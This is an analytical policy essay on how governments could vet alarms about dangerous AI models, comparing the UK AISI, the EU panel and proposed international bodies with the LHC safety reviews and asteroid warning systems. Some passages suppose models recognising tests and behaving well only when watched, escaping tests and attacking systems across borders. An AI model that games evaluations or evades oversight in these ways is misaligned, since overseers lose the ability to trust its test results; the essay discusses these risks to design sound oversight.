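The UK founded AISI in 2023 as a research organisation within government. Its main job is to measure what models can do, which makes it more like a volcano observatory than a crisis committee. Its staff test new models regularly, often before release, so they have earlier results to compare with when someone claims a model has become dangerous. They can also run their own experiments instead of relying on a company's summary.

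AISI publishes many of its findings, including an embarrassing report on the incident during its own test in July. That candour makes its reassuring findings more believable. However, AISI investigated its own mistake. When a testing body causes an incident, another organisation should lead the inquiry, just as airlines do not normally investigate their own crashes.

AISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It is not a regulator, and it can't compel a company to provide a model, postpone a release, withdraw a product or fix a fault. Suppose its testers found that a new model could break into power companies' networks. They could tell the developer, ministers and the national cyber security agency the same day, and publish a warning if the developer did nothing. The developer would have good commercial reasons to cooperate, but no legal duty to follow AISI's advice.

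AISI relies on agreements for access, so it, like METR, also has a reason not to anger the companies it tests. A law guaranteeing access would remove most of that pressure, even if AISI still had no power to restrict a model.

### The international pledges of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement led by Finland and Norway. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

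An emergency meeting of states could be valuable, for example when a model is running on computers in several countries and no single government can shut it down. But before the meeting can start, someone has to decide that a threshold has been crossed, which is often a matter of judgement. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about one threshold, and governments would have much more at stake in such a dispute. The new institution would therefore need its own vetting body or an agreed way of using national ones.

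Canada, Germany and Singapore signed, but the published list of signatories doesn't include the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, or the UK or France. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Politico report that Washington opposes international regulation because it could hold back innovation, and that Trump has dismissed AI's existential risks as a "hoax". The EU renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, but von der Leyen expects progress to take time.

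Some of the largest AI companies joined a declaration in Paris on 9 November. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Depending on who receives the warnings and how quickly, this could make it less likely that a country hears months late about an attack on its own systems, as Australia did. A warning sent only to other companies might help them fix a shared weakness, but it would leave governments relying on the press.

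Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but can't force countries to follow its recommendations. Such a board could still help in an emergency if its members already knew one another and had agreed on what evidence to exchange.

### How the bodies compare

The table sets the existing arrangements beside the institution in the leaders' call.

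| | EU panel and AI Office | US federal government | UK AISI | Proposed international institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to evidence** | Can compel answers, but few panel members see them | Mostly voluntary before release; the Federal Trade Commission can demand records | By agreement with developers | Meant to enable verification, but nobody has settled how |
| **Speed** | Two weeks for each AI Office decision | Days, as in June 2026 | Can start as soon as it has the model | Unknown |
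| **Independence** | Members can't work for AI providers, but the Commission appoints them and handles their alerts | Unclear who judged the danger in June | Part of government; has no models to sell | Would depend on the states that join |
| **Power over a model** | Can order withdrawal and impose fines; disputed for models in testing | Has forced a withdrawal through export controls | None | Could call states together |
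| **Publication** | Opinions and recommendations, with exceptions; alerts not mentioned | Testing framework unpublished | Publishes many test results and its own incident report | Unknown |

For the invented blackout claim, AISI would probably find out first whether the model could break into the test network, if the developer had given AISI access. The US government could get the model withdrawn soonest, but power companies might never learn what the weakness was. The EU panel has the best rules for turning expert judgement into a formal decision, though the decision might come too late.

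A country could combine regular testing like AISI's, a panel like the EU's, and an official who can act the same day. The official should have to publish the panel's finding with any order, or soon afterwards in an emergency. Most of these parts already exist somewhere, so the main difficulty is connecting them.

### Stronger powers to investigate

Several groups want governments to stop relying on what companies choose to disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research organisation, called for mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use models internally. Arnold also wanted governments to define, before the next major incident, how they would respond. Europe and some American states already require reports, so the power to investigate and the information about internal use would add the most. The most capable model in the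 world may be one that a company uses only internally, and officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists.

Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They want the AI Office to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to build the capacity to check companies' statements, for example about how much computing power they use and how their models score in tests. The second request is more urgent for judging alarms, because a team that can rerun a company's test might establish within days whether a claim is true, while a large fine takes a long time to impose and may not reduce an immediate danger.

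### Regular interviews with developers' staff

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed that governments regularly interview people who work on the most advanced AI. At the time, few officials had any routine way of hearing what those people expected or feared. METR's interviews at Anthropic have since shown that the idea is practical.

Regular interviews would give officials a baseline of normal activity. By asking the same questions every quarter, they might notice that researchers had begun to expect a dangerous ability to arrive a year sooner than before. Routine interviews would also protect people who have a concern to report, because talking to the government wouldn't single them out.

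Random interviews with researchers are a poor way to catch a sudden problem. Suppose that six of a company's 200 researchers have seen an alarming test result, and officials interview 15 researchers chosen at random. The chance of speaking to at least one of the six is about 38%. If officials make a new random selection each quarter, the chance rises to about 85% over a year. Even then, the person has to be willing to talk, and some employees may not be after the dismissals at OpenAI.

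Interviews can also mislead if the questions are badly framed, which was one of METR's complaints about a staff survey at Anthropic. Officials should therefore ask for specific observations, such as "What did a model do this month that surprised you?", and use the answers to decide which records to request. They should choose the interviewees themselves, because a company could otherwise offer its most reassuring staff. Interviews would cost little to add to testing, but they could not replace it.

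### A reserve of cleared experts

Another proposal, from 2025, is for governments to keep a reserve of outside experts who already have security clearances and can join an emergency team at short notice. With such a reserve, officials could have briefed independent cryptographers immediately about the encryption weaknesses of December 2026. In June, a few of these experts could have checked the case for withdrawing Anthropic's models while the order was in force.

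The EU already has the start of a reserve of experts. Qualified applicants whom the Commission didn't appoint to its panel go on a list for the rest of the two-year term, to replace members who leave. The Commission could also use the list to find extra specialists in an emergency, after checking their conflicts of interest and clearing them to see confidential material.

Security clearance solves only part of the access problem. It lets someone see a government's secrets but doesn't entitle them to see a company's, so the government would also need confidentiality agreements that developers have signed in advance. Clearances are also national, so a British specialist might be the best person to judge an American model but be unable to read the American file unless the two governments had already agreed to share it.

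The reserve would need several experts in each field. Suppose each expert has a 50% chance of being available and free of conflicts when an alarm comes. With two experts in a field, there is a 25% chance that neither can help. With five, the chance that none can help falls to about 3%, so covering eight fields would take 40 people. Even that may be too few for a claim about the whole industry, because many experts might have to step aside over the same conflict of interest. A government could test the reserve cheaply by telephoning everyone on the list twice a year, without warning, and counting how many could start that day.

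## Where the comparison with earthquakes and volcanoes fails

Unlike an earthquake fault, an AI model has an owner, can be switched off, and can behave differently when it is being watched. Some of these differences make a vetting body's work harder and a few make it easier. Two other precedents are closer to AI in some respects. One is the safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The other is the system astronomers use to check whether an asteroid will hit the Earth.

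### There is no long record of AI catastrophes

When Japan's weather agency issued its first megaquake advisory, it could draw on a record of 1,437 large earthquakes going back to 1904. The physics of faults hasn't changed in that time, so the old cases are still useful. An AI body has no such record, and any it starts will go out of date because AI companies replace their leading models within months. The body should therefore record the model, its tools and its safeguards for every incident and near miss, and give recent cases more weight.

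One advantage of AI is that testers can put a new model into a copy of an old incident, as Anthropic did after the PyPI case, whereas seismologists can't replay an earthquake on a different fault. A body that reran every incident on file with each new model would learn more from a short record than an earthquake council could.

### The owner can stop the hazard, and also holds the measurements

An earthquake council can only help people prepare or get out of the way. An AI company, however, can keep a model off the market, so a vetting body can ask the company to show that the model is safe before anyone has to show that it is dangerous. Because a pause by one company doesn't stop its competitors, the vetting body should also state in its finding how much of the danger would remain if they carried on.

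Volcano observatories own their instruments, whereas the company that wants to release an AI model usually holds the evidence about that model. The vetting body therefore needs a rule for missing data, or a company with alarming logs would do better to keep them secret. One option is to assume that withheld records show the worst that is reasonably likely, but only when deciding on minor, temporary precautions. The company could end the precaution by handing over the records.

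### Warnings and reassurances can make money

Iben Browning had a financial interest in his earthquake prediction because he sold a newsletter. But the sums in AI are far larger, and people can profit from reassuring claims as well as frightening ones. A frightening claim can make a product look powerful or damage a competitor, while a reassuring one can keep a product's release from being delayed.

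Earthquake councils have had little need to stop people from trading on their findings early, but an AI body would. Share prices moved sharply after the encryption warnings of December 2026, so anyone who knew a panel's finding a day early could make a lot of money. Conflict-of-interest rules for members deal with only part of this problem. The body should also ban its members and staff from trading on its work, and publish each finding to everyone at the same moment, as statistical agencies do with employment figures.

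### A model may notice that someone is testing it

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would attack outside systems if it had the opportunity. A safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. Now suppose dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so they pass 60% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 7%.

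Before accepting a good test result, a panel should therefore check how often the model can distinguish tests from real work. It should keep some tests unpublished, so that developers can't train models on them, and compare the results with logs from ordinary use. A failed test is still strong evidence of danger, because a model is unlikely to seem more dangerous in a test than it is.

### How CERN argued that its collider was safe

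Earthquake councils can learn from their mistakes, as NEPEC could after Parkfield, but the worst AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Physicists had to address the possibility of such a disaster before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider, because critics feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet.

CERN, which built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), asked for a safety report in 2003 and an update in 2008. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied heavily on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. The LHC would produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors during its planned life. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have already struck the Earth. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of the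 LHC's whole planned run about 100,000 times without destroying the planet.

This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap with white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop the fast black holes. If these black holes existed and grew quickly, they would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see today.

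Cosmic rays have been hitting Earth for billions of years, causing collisions more energetic than those in particle colliders, and this is strong evidence that colliders won't destroy the planet. AI has no comparable natural record. Years of uneventful use are good evidence about an old model's safety, but the next model may be able to do things that no earlier system could.

### The complaint that physicists were reviewing themselves

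Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 report worked in CERN's own theory division. One of them, Mangano, had also co-written the paper on which the black hole argument depended. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) pointed out that it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety assessment by its own employees. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were very slight but that courts should be willing to examine them.

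Shortly before the LHC's first beam in September 2008, CERN cited as an outside check the unanimous endorsement of the findings by its Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 external scientists. According to the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five had examined the documents first. But external scientists could still share CERN's outlook. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came to it for their research, so it would have been hard to find a qualified reviewer with no interest in the machine, and it is hard to find such disinterested experts for AI too.

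Johnson also showed that the wording grew stronger as it moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety report found "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee described the evidence as "excluding any possibility" of danger. The evidence hadn't improved between these versions. A vetting body could prevent this by requiring every official summary to repeat the experts' conclusion word for word.

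The main argument also changed. The 2003 reviewers relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that small black holes evaporate, an effect nobody had observed directly. The 2008 reviewers relied more on evidence from stars. Johnson saw a pattern of confident assurances that physicists later abandoned. A kinder reading is that the 2008 case was stronger because it no longer depended on one theory.

In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, an outsider, posted a paper arguing that some risk remained and suggesting that CERN raise the collider's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently, but Johnson notes that they ignored some of his other points. The physicist Francesco Calogero had already proposed a better arrangement, in which a "blue team" assesses the risk as objectively as it can and a "red team" tries to prove that the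 experiment is dangerous. An AI body could hire a red team to challenge any finding that a model is safe, and draw some of the team's members from fields that don't depend on AI companies, such as statistics or nuclear safety.

### Adding the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is only the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

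*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Here *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound, and the vertical line means "if". The first row of the table is the paper's own example. The other two rows describe an invented case in which an AI company wants to release a model.

| | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
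|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ord and colleagues' example** | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| **AI model, one safety argument** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| **AI model, two independent arguments** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400 (both flawed) | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 29,000 |

In the first row, the possibility of a mistake makes the risk a thousand times larger than the report's figure. In the second, halving the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would barely change the total. A second argument helps much more if it is independent of the first. Two arguments that rely on the same test results could both fail because of a single bug.

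A one-in-1,000 chance of error seems plausible even for a careful report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. One safety paper for an earlier American collider relied on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

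"Probing the Improbable" sorts mistakes into three kinds. A calculation can contain a slip. A model can leave something out. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Or the underlying theory can be wrong. For an AI model, these mistakes might be a bug in the scoring code, a test that doesn't resemble real use, and a mistaken belief that good behaviour in tests carries over to the real world. An error rate of one in a thousand looks optimistic for AI. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its reassuring explanation of the July 2026 break-ins after about two months.

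The weak point in the method is that the risk if the argument is flawed is usually a guess. If the figure in the first row were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admitted they had little idea what this number should be for the LHC. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low, and called for more analysis before the LHC started.

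CERN went ahead, and the LHC has run for years without harm. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster would almost certainly have the same history, so this record does not show that concern about a small risk was mistaken. Nor can it confirm an estimate that small, so a panel shouldn't publish the total from this formula as if it were a measurement. The formula is more useful for deciding what to check next.

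Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed also lowers extreme estimates of danger. If a campaigner's argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%, the overall risk is about 90%. The correction is small for most probabilities between the very low and the very high.

### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. He compares AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could cause the seals to fail. NASA officials objected to the warning, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died.

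Price acknowledges that the shuttle case differs from AI in important ways. The engineers had designed the part that failed, and everyone knew whose job it was to assess their warning, whereas AI experts disagree with one another and no institution clearly has that job. But the shuttle carried seven people, and the worst AI disaster could kill eight billion. Because wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously, Price puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss it.

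Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, though possibilities include a new model or a year of using one. A body that applied the limit literally could also never clear a model. Even if a developer's safety argument had only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of a serious accident given a flaw would have to be below one in 10,000, which nobody could demonstrate.

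Critics say that such reasoning would forbid almost everything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Price answers that experts do not consider the risk from AI tiny. A vetting body can avoid much of the dispute by requiring different amounts of evidence for different steps. Very little evidence should be enough for it to hear a claim and ask for records. Withdrawing a model needs stronger evidence, as the cost–loss rule implies, and can also be dangerous if people are using the model to defend their systems.

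### The asteroid scare of 1998

On 11 March 1998, Brian Marsden announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in 2028. Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). He called a collision unlikely but "not entirely out of the question", and the story made headlines around the world.

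*The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998) explains why nobody caught the mistake beforehand. Marsden had a policy of holding observations for a month, and he evaluated them himself before sharing them, without checking the result with colleagues elsewhere. Other astronomers persuaded him to release the latest data within hours, and within a few more hours they had calculated that the chance of a collision in 2028 was practically zero. The next day, astronomers found images from 1990 that confirmed the asteroid would miss. JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by Comfortable Distance in 2028* (1998) says two scientists at that NASA laboratory had ruled out an impact before the images turned up.

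Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, replied that the announcement prompted the search for old images. He also argued that, without those images, the asteroid might have had an almost 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a later year. He was right that other astronomers had neglected the asteroid. According to Chapman, the data already public in December 1997 would have ruled out a 2028 impact if anyone had done the calculation. But Marsden could have telephoned a few observatories to ask for old images without alarming the public.

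### From a secret committee to two public calculations

The IAU responded with a review procedure and the Torino scale. The IAU's *Dealing With the Impact Hazard* (1999) announced the scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The IAU warned from the start that a newly discovered asteroid might temporarily rank above 0 because its orbit was still uncertain.

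IAU's *Position Statement* (2001) set out a procedure in which an astronomer with a worrying prediction could send the data and calculations to a team of five specialists, who would normally reply within 72 hours. The review was voluntary and confidential, and astronomers could publish regardless of what the reviewers concluded. Seventy-two hours would also be a good target for reviewing many AI claims.

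In a discussion printed with Engvold's *The IAU Role* (2007), an astronomer named Harris said the committee had "backfired" because it evaluated possible collisions essentially in secret. Giovanni Valsecchi, one of the five reviewers, replied that checking a result before announcing it is not secrecy. From 2002, two independent computer systems, one in Europe and one in California, replaced the committee. Both calculated the chance of impact from the same public observations, and when their results agreed, the teams posted them within minutes. The European team's software was also public, so anyone could repeat its calculations.

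This would be the best model for AI if the data were public. While the data remain confidential, a government could at least have two teams analyse the same logs separately and compare their answers before either speaks to the company again. That would catch many calculation errors, but it wouldn't catch false or incomplete logs.

Even the asteroid system long depended on goodwill. SpaceRef reported on a later false alarm that astronomers dismissed in less than half a day, mostly through unofficial and often unfunded work.

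### Why a rising probability can come before an all-clear

In December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025), the chance was 1.2% on 27 January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls this the highest chance the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The chance fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% by 23 February. The asteroid had reached level 3 on the Torino scale, and *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) says no other had gone above level 2 since Apophis in 2004.

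The estimated probability of impact rose because astronomers were learning more, even though the asteroid was going to miss. In a simplified example, the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line, and that is the probability of impact. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on the line, the probability rises to 3.2%. When the line shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops to zero.

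The rise in the estimated impact probability gave no reason to expect a further rise. In the example, 60% of asteroids that start at 1.3% drop to zero when the line shortens and the other 40% go up to 3.2%, so the average remains 1.3%. Of those that reach 3.2%, about 97 in 100 will still miss. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. While the probability was still rising, the agency had told the public to expect this pattern.

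Astronomers later ruled out the less serious possibility that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, which they had given a chance of about 4%. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres.

An AI panel could see the same pattern when it investigates a fixed fact, such as whether a model escaped from a test last week. The probability of an escape may climb as the panel rules out harmless explanations, then fall to zero when it finds one decisive log. But an AI danger can also grow during the investigation if a company improves the model or attackers get hold of it, whereas an asteroid's orbit stays much the same while people study it. Whenever a panel raises its estimate, it should say whether it has learned more about the same danger or the danger itself has increased.

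### When harm can cross borders at once

An earthquake usually affects one country or a few neighbours, so a national council can advise a national government. Nobody knew which country, if any, the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit, but astronomers had agreed in advance whom to tell. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and the UN's space office passes the warning to all member states.

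An AI body needs a similar threshold, above which its staff notify other governments without waiting for a minister's permission. Such a rule would have saved Australia about three months in 2026 if it had bound American officials and they had known about the Medicare breach. Astronomers had nearly eight years before the possible asteroid impact, but an AI agent can attack systems in several countries in an afternoon, so each government would need someone on call. Details of an AI attack, unlike an asteroid's orbit, could also help someone do harm, so the first warning should list the systems to protect and leave out how to attack them.

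### Whether an official body would make things worse

Creating an official body could slow governments down. A minister who would have acted on Monday may decide to wait for the panel's report on Thursday, and a company that wants more time can ask for another review. NEPEC took five months to answer the first request about Browning, and an EU alert could take more than seven weeks. A strict deadline would help, and so would a rule that lets officials order cheap, reversible precautions before the panel reports and bars them from citing an unfinished review as a reason to do nothing.

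Capture is a more serious worry. AI companies supply most of the evidence, employ many of the experts, and will still be dealing with the panel long after the public has lost interest. A government can also capture its own panel through its choice of members. A captured panel can be worse than none, because officials can use it to make false reassurance more believable, as they did with a scientific commission in L'Aquila.

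The usual reply is that somebody will judge these claims anyway, since leaving a model running after an alarm is also a decision. Price similarly argues that people have to use rough probabilities when doing nothing is just one of the options. Without an official body, the judgement may fall to a few people whom nobody can question. In 1998, one astronomer with private data caused worldwide alarm. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and outsiders still can't tell who assessed the danger.

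This reply shows that someone will decide, but not that a panel would decide better. A panel that can't see the logs and can't publish its reasons would mostly repeat what the company or the minister told it, giving those claims more authority than they deserve. A government that won't grant the panel either of these powers would do better not to set one up. If it grants both, other people can at least see the panel's mistakes and correct them.

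A second body in another country would provide a further check, as the second asteroid system did. For example, the UK's testing institute and the EU's panel could each write down a probability before seeing the other's. If one government had pressured its experts, a large gap between the two figures might be the first sign. But if both bodies depended on the same company for their data, they could agree and both be wrong.
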